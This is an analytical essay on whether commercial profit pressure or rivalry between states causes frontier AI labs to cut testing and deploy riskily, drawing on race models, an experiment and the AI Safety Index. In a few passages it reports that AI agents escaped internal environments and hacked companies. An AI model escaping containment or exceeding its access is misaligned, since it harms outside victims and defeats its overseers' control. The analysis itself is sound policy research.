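# Profit Pressure and State Competition as Causes of Risky Frontier AI Deployment

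## The question and the evidence that can answer it

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. About ten organisations qualify, most of them in the United States and China. Before a lab deploys a new model, its staff and sometimes outsiders test it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers. Labs usually publish the results of this pre-deployment testing in a document called a system card. Several labs also have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities require particular safeguards or require the lab to halt.

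In recent years some of these labs have cut their testing short, softened their rules or released models whose risks they had not finished assessing. Observers usually offer two explanations. Profit pressure is the push from revenue, investors and commercial rivals to deploy sooner or spend less on safety. State competition is rivalry between governments over AI leadership, and what governments do to labs because of it. The two call for different remedies. A single country can make rushing less profitable for its companies through liability or mandatory testing, but it cannot end a rivalry with another government on its own.

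### The labs and their owners

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and is now a for-profit company under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation controls the company's board and can veto new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The company's money comes from outside investors. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Microsoft held about 27 percent after the restructuring of October 2025, though share sales since then will have diluted that stake. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. SoftBank's stake had reached about 13 percent by November, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

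Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google together hold 28 percent of the company, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Both also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with them. Amazon therefore has tens of billions of dollars at stake in each of two competing labs.

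The other American labs draw on larger businesses. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, Meta builds its models in-house, and xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. In China, Alibaba Cloud belongs to the retail group Alibaba, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University. Mistral, in France, has private investors.

### What counts as riskier deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally, with customers or the public, or internally, with the lab's staff and in its research. A deployment counts as riskier if it involves less testing, weaker safeguards or less disclosure than the lab's earlier practice or stated rules.

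That definition compares a lab with its own past, so it can miss risky conduct that doesn't change. A lab that never tested much has little room to get worse, so it can look steady while being the most careless of the group. A lab that gives each new model the same four weeks of testing will also look steady, although four weeks may be ample for a weak model and far too little for one that can find unknown flaws in operating systems. The advantage of the definition is that researchers can date a change in one lab's conduct and compare it with what was happening to the lab at the time.

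Internal use counts for two reasons. First, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, according to the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Second, those systems can do damage before any customer has access to them. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that in the summer of 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

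Testing has not caught up with internal use. Of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, saying that outsiders finished "after some period of broad internal use". A count of public releases alone would miss that period. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment.

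### Four explanations that often run together

Most of the literature treats competition between companies and competition between countries as one thing. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined a "race to the bottom" as a scenario in which "actors like companies or nation states" put rapid development ahead of safety. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds. The experts rated "competitive dynamics" among the most severe, at 3.49 on a five-point scale. On average, they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments continue as they are. But the study's definition covered "AI developers or state-like actors" seeking "strategic or economic advantage", so the ratings don't show which kind of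 competition the experts feared.

Bengio and colleagues come closer to separating the two causes. They first argue that a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one, and that much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The extent of the company's liability under existing law is also unclear. Several developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well these work over time. They then extend the argument to countries. A government that sees AI as strategically important may hesitate to impose measures that slow its own labs, particularly if it believes other governments are not doing the same.

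Bengio and colleagues present all of this only as possible, and they do not estimate how much either pressure contributes. Competition also does not necessarily lead to carelessness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome, so any effect on testing or release dates has to be shown for each setting.

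A lab may have three distinct motives for releasing a model early. The first is profit, which might lead even a monopolist to release early if it had bills to pay. The second is beating a commercial rival, which researchers and executives care about for standing and recruitment as well as money. The third is national advantage. The people who run a lab may want their country to lead, in which case they would tolerate a launch by a domestic rival but not by a foreign one. The term "profit pressure" covers the first two motives because investors and rivals usually push labs in the same direction, though either motive can be present without the other.

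Some experimental evidence suggests that rivalry itself contributes to risky development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices varied with the opponent's last move and with who was ahead, and people who were behind chose Unsafe more often. Risk preference alone did not explain the pattern. However, the game was highly simplified, and it cannot show whether real labs are reacting to domestic or foreign rivals.

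The fourth explanation is that a lab believes its own lead makes the world safer. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lays out the economic version of this argument, which is that intense competition may leave society no time to install guardrails, so a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable, and that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. A lab that accepts this argument has a reason to hurry that is independent of profit and of competition between states.

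The belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to hurry anyway, which makes sincerity hard to judge from statements. One distinctive consequence of the belief is that someone who wants the lead for the sake of safety should use it to improve safety once they have it. Anthropic's revised framework, as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, roughly fits this reasoning. The company will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", though a company guarding its market share could have written the same sentence.

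### Five tests

Each of the four explanations predicts something different in the record. The table lists the predictions and a short name for each test.

| Test | If the lab wants profit | If it wants to beat a commercial rival | If it wants its country to lead | If it believes its lead makes the world safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what event does a release follow? | A funding round, a cash shortage, a big customer's deadline | A launch by a lab selling to the same customers | A foreign lab's advance, or a request from its own government | An advance by a lab it thinks careless, in any country |
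| Ownership: do labs with weaker profit motives behave differently? | Yes, they test for longer | Not much | Not much | Only if their leaders hold different beliefs |
| Jurisdiction: do labs under different governments behave differently? | No, if their finances are alike | No, if they share customers | Yes, labs in the rival states hurry most | No |
| Rulebook: which rivals do the lab's own rules name? | None; the exceptions concern cost | "Competitors" or "other developers" | Foreign states or their labs | Less careful developers |
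| Relief: what happens when one pressure weakens? | Testing lengthens once money is secure | Testing lengthens once the rival stumbles | Testing lengthens once governments reach a deal | Testing lengthens whenever the lead grows |

The trigger test is the easiest to run, but it is also the most prone to false positives. Suppose rival labs together launch thirty notable models a year at random times. The chance of at least one launch in the two weeks before any given date is then 1 − e^(−30 × 14/365), or about 68 percent. So "they released it days after their rival did" would be true of most releases, including those that nobody rushed. The test becomes informative when a lab's launches cluster after rivals' launches more tightly than random dates would, or when someone can show that the lab moved a date it had already set. Government involvement now also affects release timing, which makes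 the test harder to interpret. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went first to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and Hashim and colleagues describe the Trump administration's approach by December 2026 as effectively approval before release.

The ownership test requires a lab whose profit motive is actually weak, and such a lab is hard to find. Anthropic has a public purpose in its charter, and this legal form may soften the demand for profit, but the company must still pay for $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases, according to its share-sale filing as reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). It will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public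 debut* (2026).

Comparisons across governments are hard to interpret because governments differ in more than their rivalries. China and the United States each impose requirements on their labs that the other does not. A Chinese lab that publishes little about safety may be racing, or it may be following rules that require disclosure to officials but not to the public.

The rulebook test relies on competitor clauses, the passages in a safety framework that let a lab relax its rules depending on what rivals do. These clauses are useful evidence because a lab writes them before it has a particular launch to excuse. But they are also public, and a lab's lawyers know that "our competitors forced us" and "our adversaries forced us" sound very different to a legislator. Some statements name both kinds of rival. When Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, they made it conditional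 on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that each could verify.

A case where one pressure eases while the other, ideally, stays the same is the closest thing to an experiment. The AI dialogue that the American and Chinese governments opened in September 2026, covered in *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), is a possible case, but a weak one so far. Two presidents discussing AI over a three-day visit may not have reduced rivalry, and a lab's testing schedule would take months to change even if they did. Anthropic's share sale is ambiguous for a different reason. On the same day, it brought in cash, which could ease profit pressure, and new shareholders, who could add to it.

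### One invented release

Suppose an American lab called Alder sells a coding assistant to businesses. It has always given outside testers eight weeks with a new model, and its framework requires a finished risk report before any broad use. On March 2, its staff start using a new model widely without a risk report. Outside testers get access on March 23. On March 30, a Chinese lab releases a strong open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. On April 2, Birch, an American company with the same customers as Alder, launches a coding model. Alder launches its own on April 13, after three weeks of outside testing, with a blog post about keeping America ahead.

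Alder's deployment was riskier in two ways. Its internal use broke its own rule in March, before either rival had launched anything, and it cut testing by five weeks for the external release.

Both launches fall in the two weeks before Alder's, so the dates can't show which one triggered it. A leaked planning document then shows that Alder had scheduled its release for May 18. On April 3, the day after Birch's launch, managers changed the date, citing two customers who had begun trials with Birch. That points to the commercial rival and makes the blog post look like a public justification rather than the real reason. On ownership, a charity-controlled lab with years of funding in hand also halves its testing that month. Profit alone would not explain that, but competition for users and staff could.

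In the jurisdiction comparison, a French lab with the same customers also hurried, while a Chinese lab that sells only at home kept to its schedule. Haste here correlates with who the labs sell to rather than where they are based, although a filing requirement in Chinese law could also explain the steady schedule. Alder's rulebook allows it to drop a safeguard if "another developer" ships a comparable model without it. The rule doesn't mention any country, which fits commercial rivalry but also fits the belief that Alder ought to lead.

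In June the American and Chinese governments agree to test models jointly, and Alder tests its next model for three weeks, as before. In September Birch withdraws its product after a security fault, and Alder tests its following model for seven weeks. If state competition were the cause of the short testing, the June agreement should have lengthened it, but it did not. The longer testing after Birch's withdrawal fits commercial pressure, but it also fits a lab that sought the lead for the sake of safety, since such a lab would test longer once it was ahead. Alder's other uses of its lead would help to decide between the two. If it raised prices and left its safety team the same size, that would favor the commercial explanation.

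Alder probably cut the outside testing mainly to keep up with Birch. State competition probably had little effect, and the evidence doesn't rule out Alder's belief in its own leadership as a cause. None of the evidence bears on the internal use in March, so that remains unexplained. The strongest piece of evidence was a leak, and without it, two of the four explanations would fit the remaining patterns about equally well.

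### Limits of the evidence

Real cases are harder to interpret than Alder's because there are few labs, and they differ in country, ownership, size and technical standing all at once. Any difference in behavior between two labs therefore has several possible explanations. Even fewer labs are useful for the rulebook test, because only five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have published safety frameworks. All five are American or American-owned, and the three Chinese companies in the index have published none.

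The labs also hold most of the facts. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how models performed on internal tests, and that much of this stays private, often for commercial reasons. The public information is largely the labs' own account. A system card can describe the tests a lab ran without revealing when or why managers set the launch date.

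The hardest problem is that commercial and state pressures rise together. In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, during a dispute with the US Defense Department, which cut its use of Claude after the company refused to allow autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Hours later, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. All of this happened within a few days, and no statistical method can determine from one such episode how much the commercial rival and the government customer each contributed to the change in Anthropic's safety rule.

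The broadest regular attempt to collect the evidence is the AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition appeared in July 2026. It covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain. It averaged the experts' grades into domain scores, and the domain scores into an overall grade.

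For the question of causes, the index is most useful as a dated archive. Of its 37 indicators, 35 carry over from the previous edition, so a reader can compare what a company did in late 2025 with what it was doing by June 2026. The grades are harder to interpret, because a company's mark can change with its conduct, with the addition of a panel member, or with the two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The margins between grades are so narrow that OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the results table and as a C+ in the text above it. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report, has to assume that official reports are true, and often cannot distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. The June 3 cut-off excludes the agents' attacks of that summer and Anthropic's listing.

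The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, lobbies on AI policy in the United States and Europe and runs public campaigns on AI risk. Its founder, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the companies are to blame for "the race condition in the first place". This advocacy affects some of the scoring. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. A company could test its models thoroughly and still score badly on both. The outside panel offers some protection against bias, but the institute chose the panel and the indicators. The documents and survey answers in the appendices are safer evidence than the letter grades on the front page.

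## How commercial competition reduces spending on safety

Precautions take staff, computing power and weeks of testing that a lab could otherwise use to get ahead. Economists study this trade-off with race models, in which rivals divide resources between speed and safety and gain from finishing first. They can use these models to work out what must be true of a market before competition leads companies to take risks they would all prefer to avoid, but not why a particular lab cut its testing.

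### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later papers still cite. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its project succeeds with probability s or ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

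A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for "enmity". In a commercial race, e would measure how much a lab loses when a competitor succeeds first. At e = 0 the lab doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The formula is the same whether the rival is a company or a country, so the model also applies to races between states.

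Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, they choose full safety.

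In the model, teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by being reckless. They also take fewer when there is more enmity between them, meaning that each team is more opposed to a rival winning. They take more precautions when skill matters more in deciding the race, because skipping precautions then gains them little.

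Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams gamble and the strong ones can afford to be careful. If everyone knows everything, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is a dangerous one. Setting μ = 1 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
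|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The table's ignorance column always has the lowest risk. Real labs publish benchmark scores with their launches, so they are closer to the right side of the table than the left.

Extra teams usually add risk, except that a larger field can be slightly safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

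The model leaves out most of what makes a lab a business. Labs compete for a single prize and have no customers, revenue or investors before one of them wins it.

### Does a longer list of rivals make things worse?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI turns out catastrophic. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the industry's spending toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

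The three economists also find a critical market size above which firms race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected payoff for them. With fewer firms, the expected payoff is positive. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists teach, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. That would explain how a company's leaders can be sincere both in warning the public about AI and in spending billions to build it.

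Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on danger reverses when the number of firms passes the cutoff. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend part of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, reaches the opposite result about the number of competitors. He finds that recklessness is greatest with exactly two competitors and falls with each additional one, though a single developer would be safest. In his model, every competitor ends up with a product, looser restrictions make the product stronger, and the least restricted product sets the risk of catastrophe for everyone. The gain from slightly loosening one's own restrictions is proportional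 to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors. That is 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The gain shrinks because a small advantage is less likely to change who wins when there are more competitors. The result holds as long as the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

The number of labs is a poor guide to risk on its own, because the effect of a new lab depends on whether it brings its own resources or takes them from the others, and on whether the danger comes only from the winner or from whichever lab is least careful. Another of Polborn's results may be more useful for interpreting what labs have actually done. In his model, all competitors end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the one that values winning most. A lab that restricts its product more than the others loses market share without making anyone safer, because the least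 careful lab has already set the risk. If a small technical lead is decisive enough, every lab drops all restrictions, even when the prize is trivial compared with what they stand to lose.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to go first

A lab can also spend less on safety by releasing its product sooner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice for two firms over two periods. Each firm can release its product immediately, which reveals whether it is safe, or spend the first period testing and release later. Testing catches some unsafe products, but not necessarily all. If an unsafe product causes a disaster, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

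To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, suppose a safe product earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 9, testing catches every fault, and a firm that releases early keeps 70 percent of the market. Suppose also that the two competing products are similar enough that their risks have a correlation of 0.5.

If each product has an 11 percent chance of being unsafe, a firm that releases its product untested loses 0.10 on average in the first period but gains about 0.17 from the head start. Both firms therefore release immediately, although their combined earnings would be higher if both waited.

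At 12 percent the expected loss doubles to 0.20, and neither firm would rush alone. But if one rushes, the other has a reason to follow, because two firms that share the market also share the first-period loss. Each firm's expected loss is then 0.10, which is less than the head start is worth. Both firms rush or both wait, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both rush a race driven by "fear of missing out". At 14 percent even half the loss is larger than the value of the head start, so both firms wait.

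Two firms are more likely to rush to market when their technology is similar. If one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, so each expects to face a competitor later and wants to be established before then.

Competition can also cause too much delay. When testing is weak and the products are alike, a firm's best available test is a rival's release. Each firm then has a reason to wait and let the other's customers find the faults, even when the two would earn more if both released early. In this model, firms rush when the danger is low and wait for each other when it is higher. When it is higher still, neither releases in the first period, whether they compete or coordinate. Outsiders therefore may not be able to tell whether a lab that delays a launch is being cautious or free-riding on a competitor's experience.

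All of this assumes that a firm can undo a bad release by withdrawing it. But a firm can't recall a model after releasing its weights, and withdrawing a model can't undo a large enough disaster that it has already caused.

### Gan's estimate of how much the contest contributes

A lab in a race has two reasons to go too fast. It wants the prize, and it ignores the danger to others (the hazard externality). Gan (2026) tries to measure each in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

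His model covers a hypothetical "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent of the computing power, and the rest goes to serving customers. Slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

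Each month of delay reduces the value of a lab's future profits by 0.25 percent. It also lowers the lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, which costs the lab another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. The lab weighs this against the danger that the delay would remove, but it counts only a third of that danger because two thirds of the loss would fall on its rivals. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percent.

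If a common rule delayed all three labs together, a much smaller reduction in the hazard would justify the delay. No lab's odds of winning would change, and the industry would take the whole danger into account, so a month's delay would be worthwhile whenever it cut the hazard by more than 0.25 percent. The table shows the results with both forces, each one alone, and neither. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to his research share.

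| Forces at work | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

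Racing therefore adds about 69 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The contest's share of this increase depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which eliminates 91 percent of the increase. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards eliminates the remaining 39 percent of the increase. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

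The order matters because the two forces multiply. The contest adds 2.5 percent to what a lab loses from a month's delay. That addition becomes 7.5 percent in the hazard reduction the lab requires if it counts only a third of the danger, but stays at 2.5 percent if it counts all of it. Quoting only the 91 percent figure therefore attributes to the contest damage that required both forces, while quoting only the 39 percent figure attributes that damage to the externality.

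Spending more on safety helps less than one might expect because racing labs respond to the lower danger by doing more capability research. In Gan's model, when every lab must put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the probability of catastrophe falls to 4.1 percent if labs follow a common rule, but is still 53.6 percent if they race. The racing labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which leaves none for customers.

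Restraint by one lab achieves little in this model. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. UChicago Harris's account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is more hopeful: a credible promise to go slower leads competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize, and that rivals speed up in response to a slight slowdown if the prize is small enough. In both models, labs have a selfish reason to want rules that bind all of them, so a lab that asks for regulation isn't necessarily acting in the public interest.

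Labs would have less incentive to race if they all published their capability findings immediately than if one lab made a promise alone. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the whole industry toward the same danger, so labs would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, open releases come late and leave much of the research private, so they remove only part of the incentive.

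### How far to trust the 65 percent

Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and he set the strength of the contest so that the model would produce that half. He did not measure the causes of racing from observations of labs. Impatience and the hazard externality together justify a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, while the assumed speed requires 8.3 percent. The contest makes up the difference because the model includes no other factor that could.

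A real lab might also hurry because it wants its country to lead or believes the world is safer with that lab in front. Fitting the model to such a lab would attribute those motives to the commercial prize too. The 65 percent therefore reflects a split between two forces within a commercial race and doesn't show what share of risky behavior comes from profit rather than state competition.

The other main inputs are hypothetical. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, removing the contest before the hazard externality closes 69 percent of the gap, and removing it afterward closes 20 percent. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality is the larger cause.

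The method breaks down when the risk is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience and the externality alone would then push labs past the assumed speed, leaving no effect to attribute to the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but argues, reasonably, that the risk during an all-out takeoff should be higher than such general estimates. Even so, someone who accepts the surveyed figures has little reason to accept the 65 percent.

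The comparison also uses an extreme common rule, which almost stops capability research by holding it at 0.06 percent of computing power for nearly six years. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best one would still leave a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

The model also does little to explain why safety budgets are small. Revenue from customers during the takeoff doesn't count toward a lab's payoff, so a lab that could choose its own safety budget would give safety the computing power it now uses to serve customers. Gan prevents this by fixing the safety share. His model leaves out the pressure to earn money this year, which would be strongest for a lab with large computing bills.

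### What people do in a simulated race

The models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the simulated race mentioned earlier, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han observed people instead. In each round, paired participants chose simultaneously between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

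The researchers varied only the highest setback risk that a player could build up, setting it at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the risk was higher, and people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. Both predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and a standard test of risk preference did not predict their choices.

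The clearest other pattern was that people copied their opponents. In the full statistical models, an opponent's Unsafe move in one round multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply in the next by about 1.8 to 1.9. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. The tendency to choose Unsafe when behind was statistically significant in only one of the two full models, and only narrowly (p = 0.048). That result applies to pairs in which both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

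In the experiment, a player's Unsafe choices put only that player at risk. Participants still chose Unsafe often, even when doing so could build up to a 90 percent chance of a setback, which suggests that competition can lead people to take risks even when they can't shift the danger onto others. However, every pair competed under the same rules and no group played without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the higher pay for Unsafe moves.

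### When profit rewards safety

In all these models, safety slows a company down or weakens its product. But fixing many ordinary faults makes a product better. A business that buys a chatbot doesn't want it to insult customers or invent refund policies, and will pay more for one that does neither.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with booking assistants. Accidents cost the agencies money through lost reputation or fines. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

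Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, and it uses that advantage to take customers from the others. The wish to take rivals' customers also drives the race in Gan's model. Whether it helps or harms safety depends on what those customers notice and pay for.

The provider's safety work benefits every agency, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the access fees it negotiates, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. Frontier labs are in the provider's position in this market. A legal minimum level of safety would raise spending, although a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy limits the model to small, frequent accidents and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

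Customers have no reason to pay for the safety of strangers. When agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal environments and broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, the victims were not harmed by a product they had bought. A lab pays for this kind of harm through legal liability, if at all.

In principle, the law could set liability to make a lab's interests match society's. Choi and colleagues find that liability should equal the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is what consumers gain for each dollar the lab earns. A lab that collects only part of a product's benefits should pay for only part of its harm, since otherwise it would hold back products that are worth having. If consumers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the right liability is a quarter of the harm.

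That policy would be enough with a single firm, but when two compete, it aligns only their joint choice with the public interest, and each may still rush to be first. Where the potential harm is large, Choi and colleagues therefore want either additional policies that make a head start less valuable or direct regulation of risky releases.

Very large harms also exceed what a company can pay. Suppose a lab worth $400 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the lab's owners can lose no more than the $400 billion it is worth, so their expected loss is at most $4 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and raising the legal penalty has no effect on it.

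In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds several other reasons frontier AI labs may spend too little on safety. Rivals can benefit from a lab's safety research without paying for it, which gives each lab a reason to do too little. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, and the lab responsible would bear only part of the loss. Young companies with overconfident founders may also misjudge rare disasters. Trout concludes that markets and liability work fairly well for small risks and for harm to a product's own users, and worst for catastrophes that harm outsiders.

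Trout sees insurance as a way to close part of that gap. An insurer that expects to pay for a disaster can charge careless labs more, inspect their work, or refuse to cover them. But insurance can also make labs less careful, because they have less reason to avoid losses that an insurer will cover. Trout has a stake in the subject because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he reports that it did not fund the research.

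Even Trout doesn't expect the insurance market to discipline AI labs on its own. Insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophes that matter most here. Critics of the idea also point out that some insurers have underpriced risks to win market share, so competition among insurers could weaken the checks on labs much as competition among labs does. Trout would prefer a legal mandate that leads to one specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally owned by the developers themselves. Each developer would then have a financial stake in how carefully its competitors behave.

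## How competition between states changes the incentives

Remedies for a commercial race, such as liability, compulsory insurance or a common limit on speed, require a government that can impose them on every competitor. No authority has that power over states. They can make agreements, but each state must judge for itself whether the others are complying and decide what to do if they aren't.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a factor for the intensity of the rivalry. A company's profits can grow even when a competitor improves, but under this formula, any gain in a rival's capability makes a country less secure. Pausing alone to make AI safer therefore always reduces a country's security by this measure. The formula has no term for a catastrophe, so it can't show how much danger a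 government would accept to stay ahead.

Governments also know less about each other than companies know about their competitors, because companies advertise what their products can do, while states often hide their weapons programs. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

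Finally, a government can order its own labs to release or withhold a model, although it has no such power over foreign labs. A lab that wants a domestic rival to slow down can only try to persuade it or lobby for a rule.

### What states know about each other

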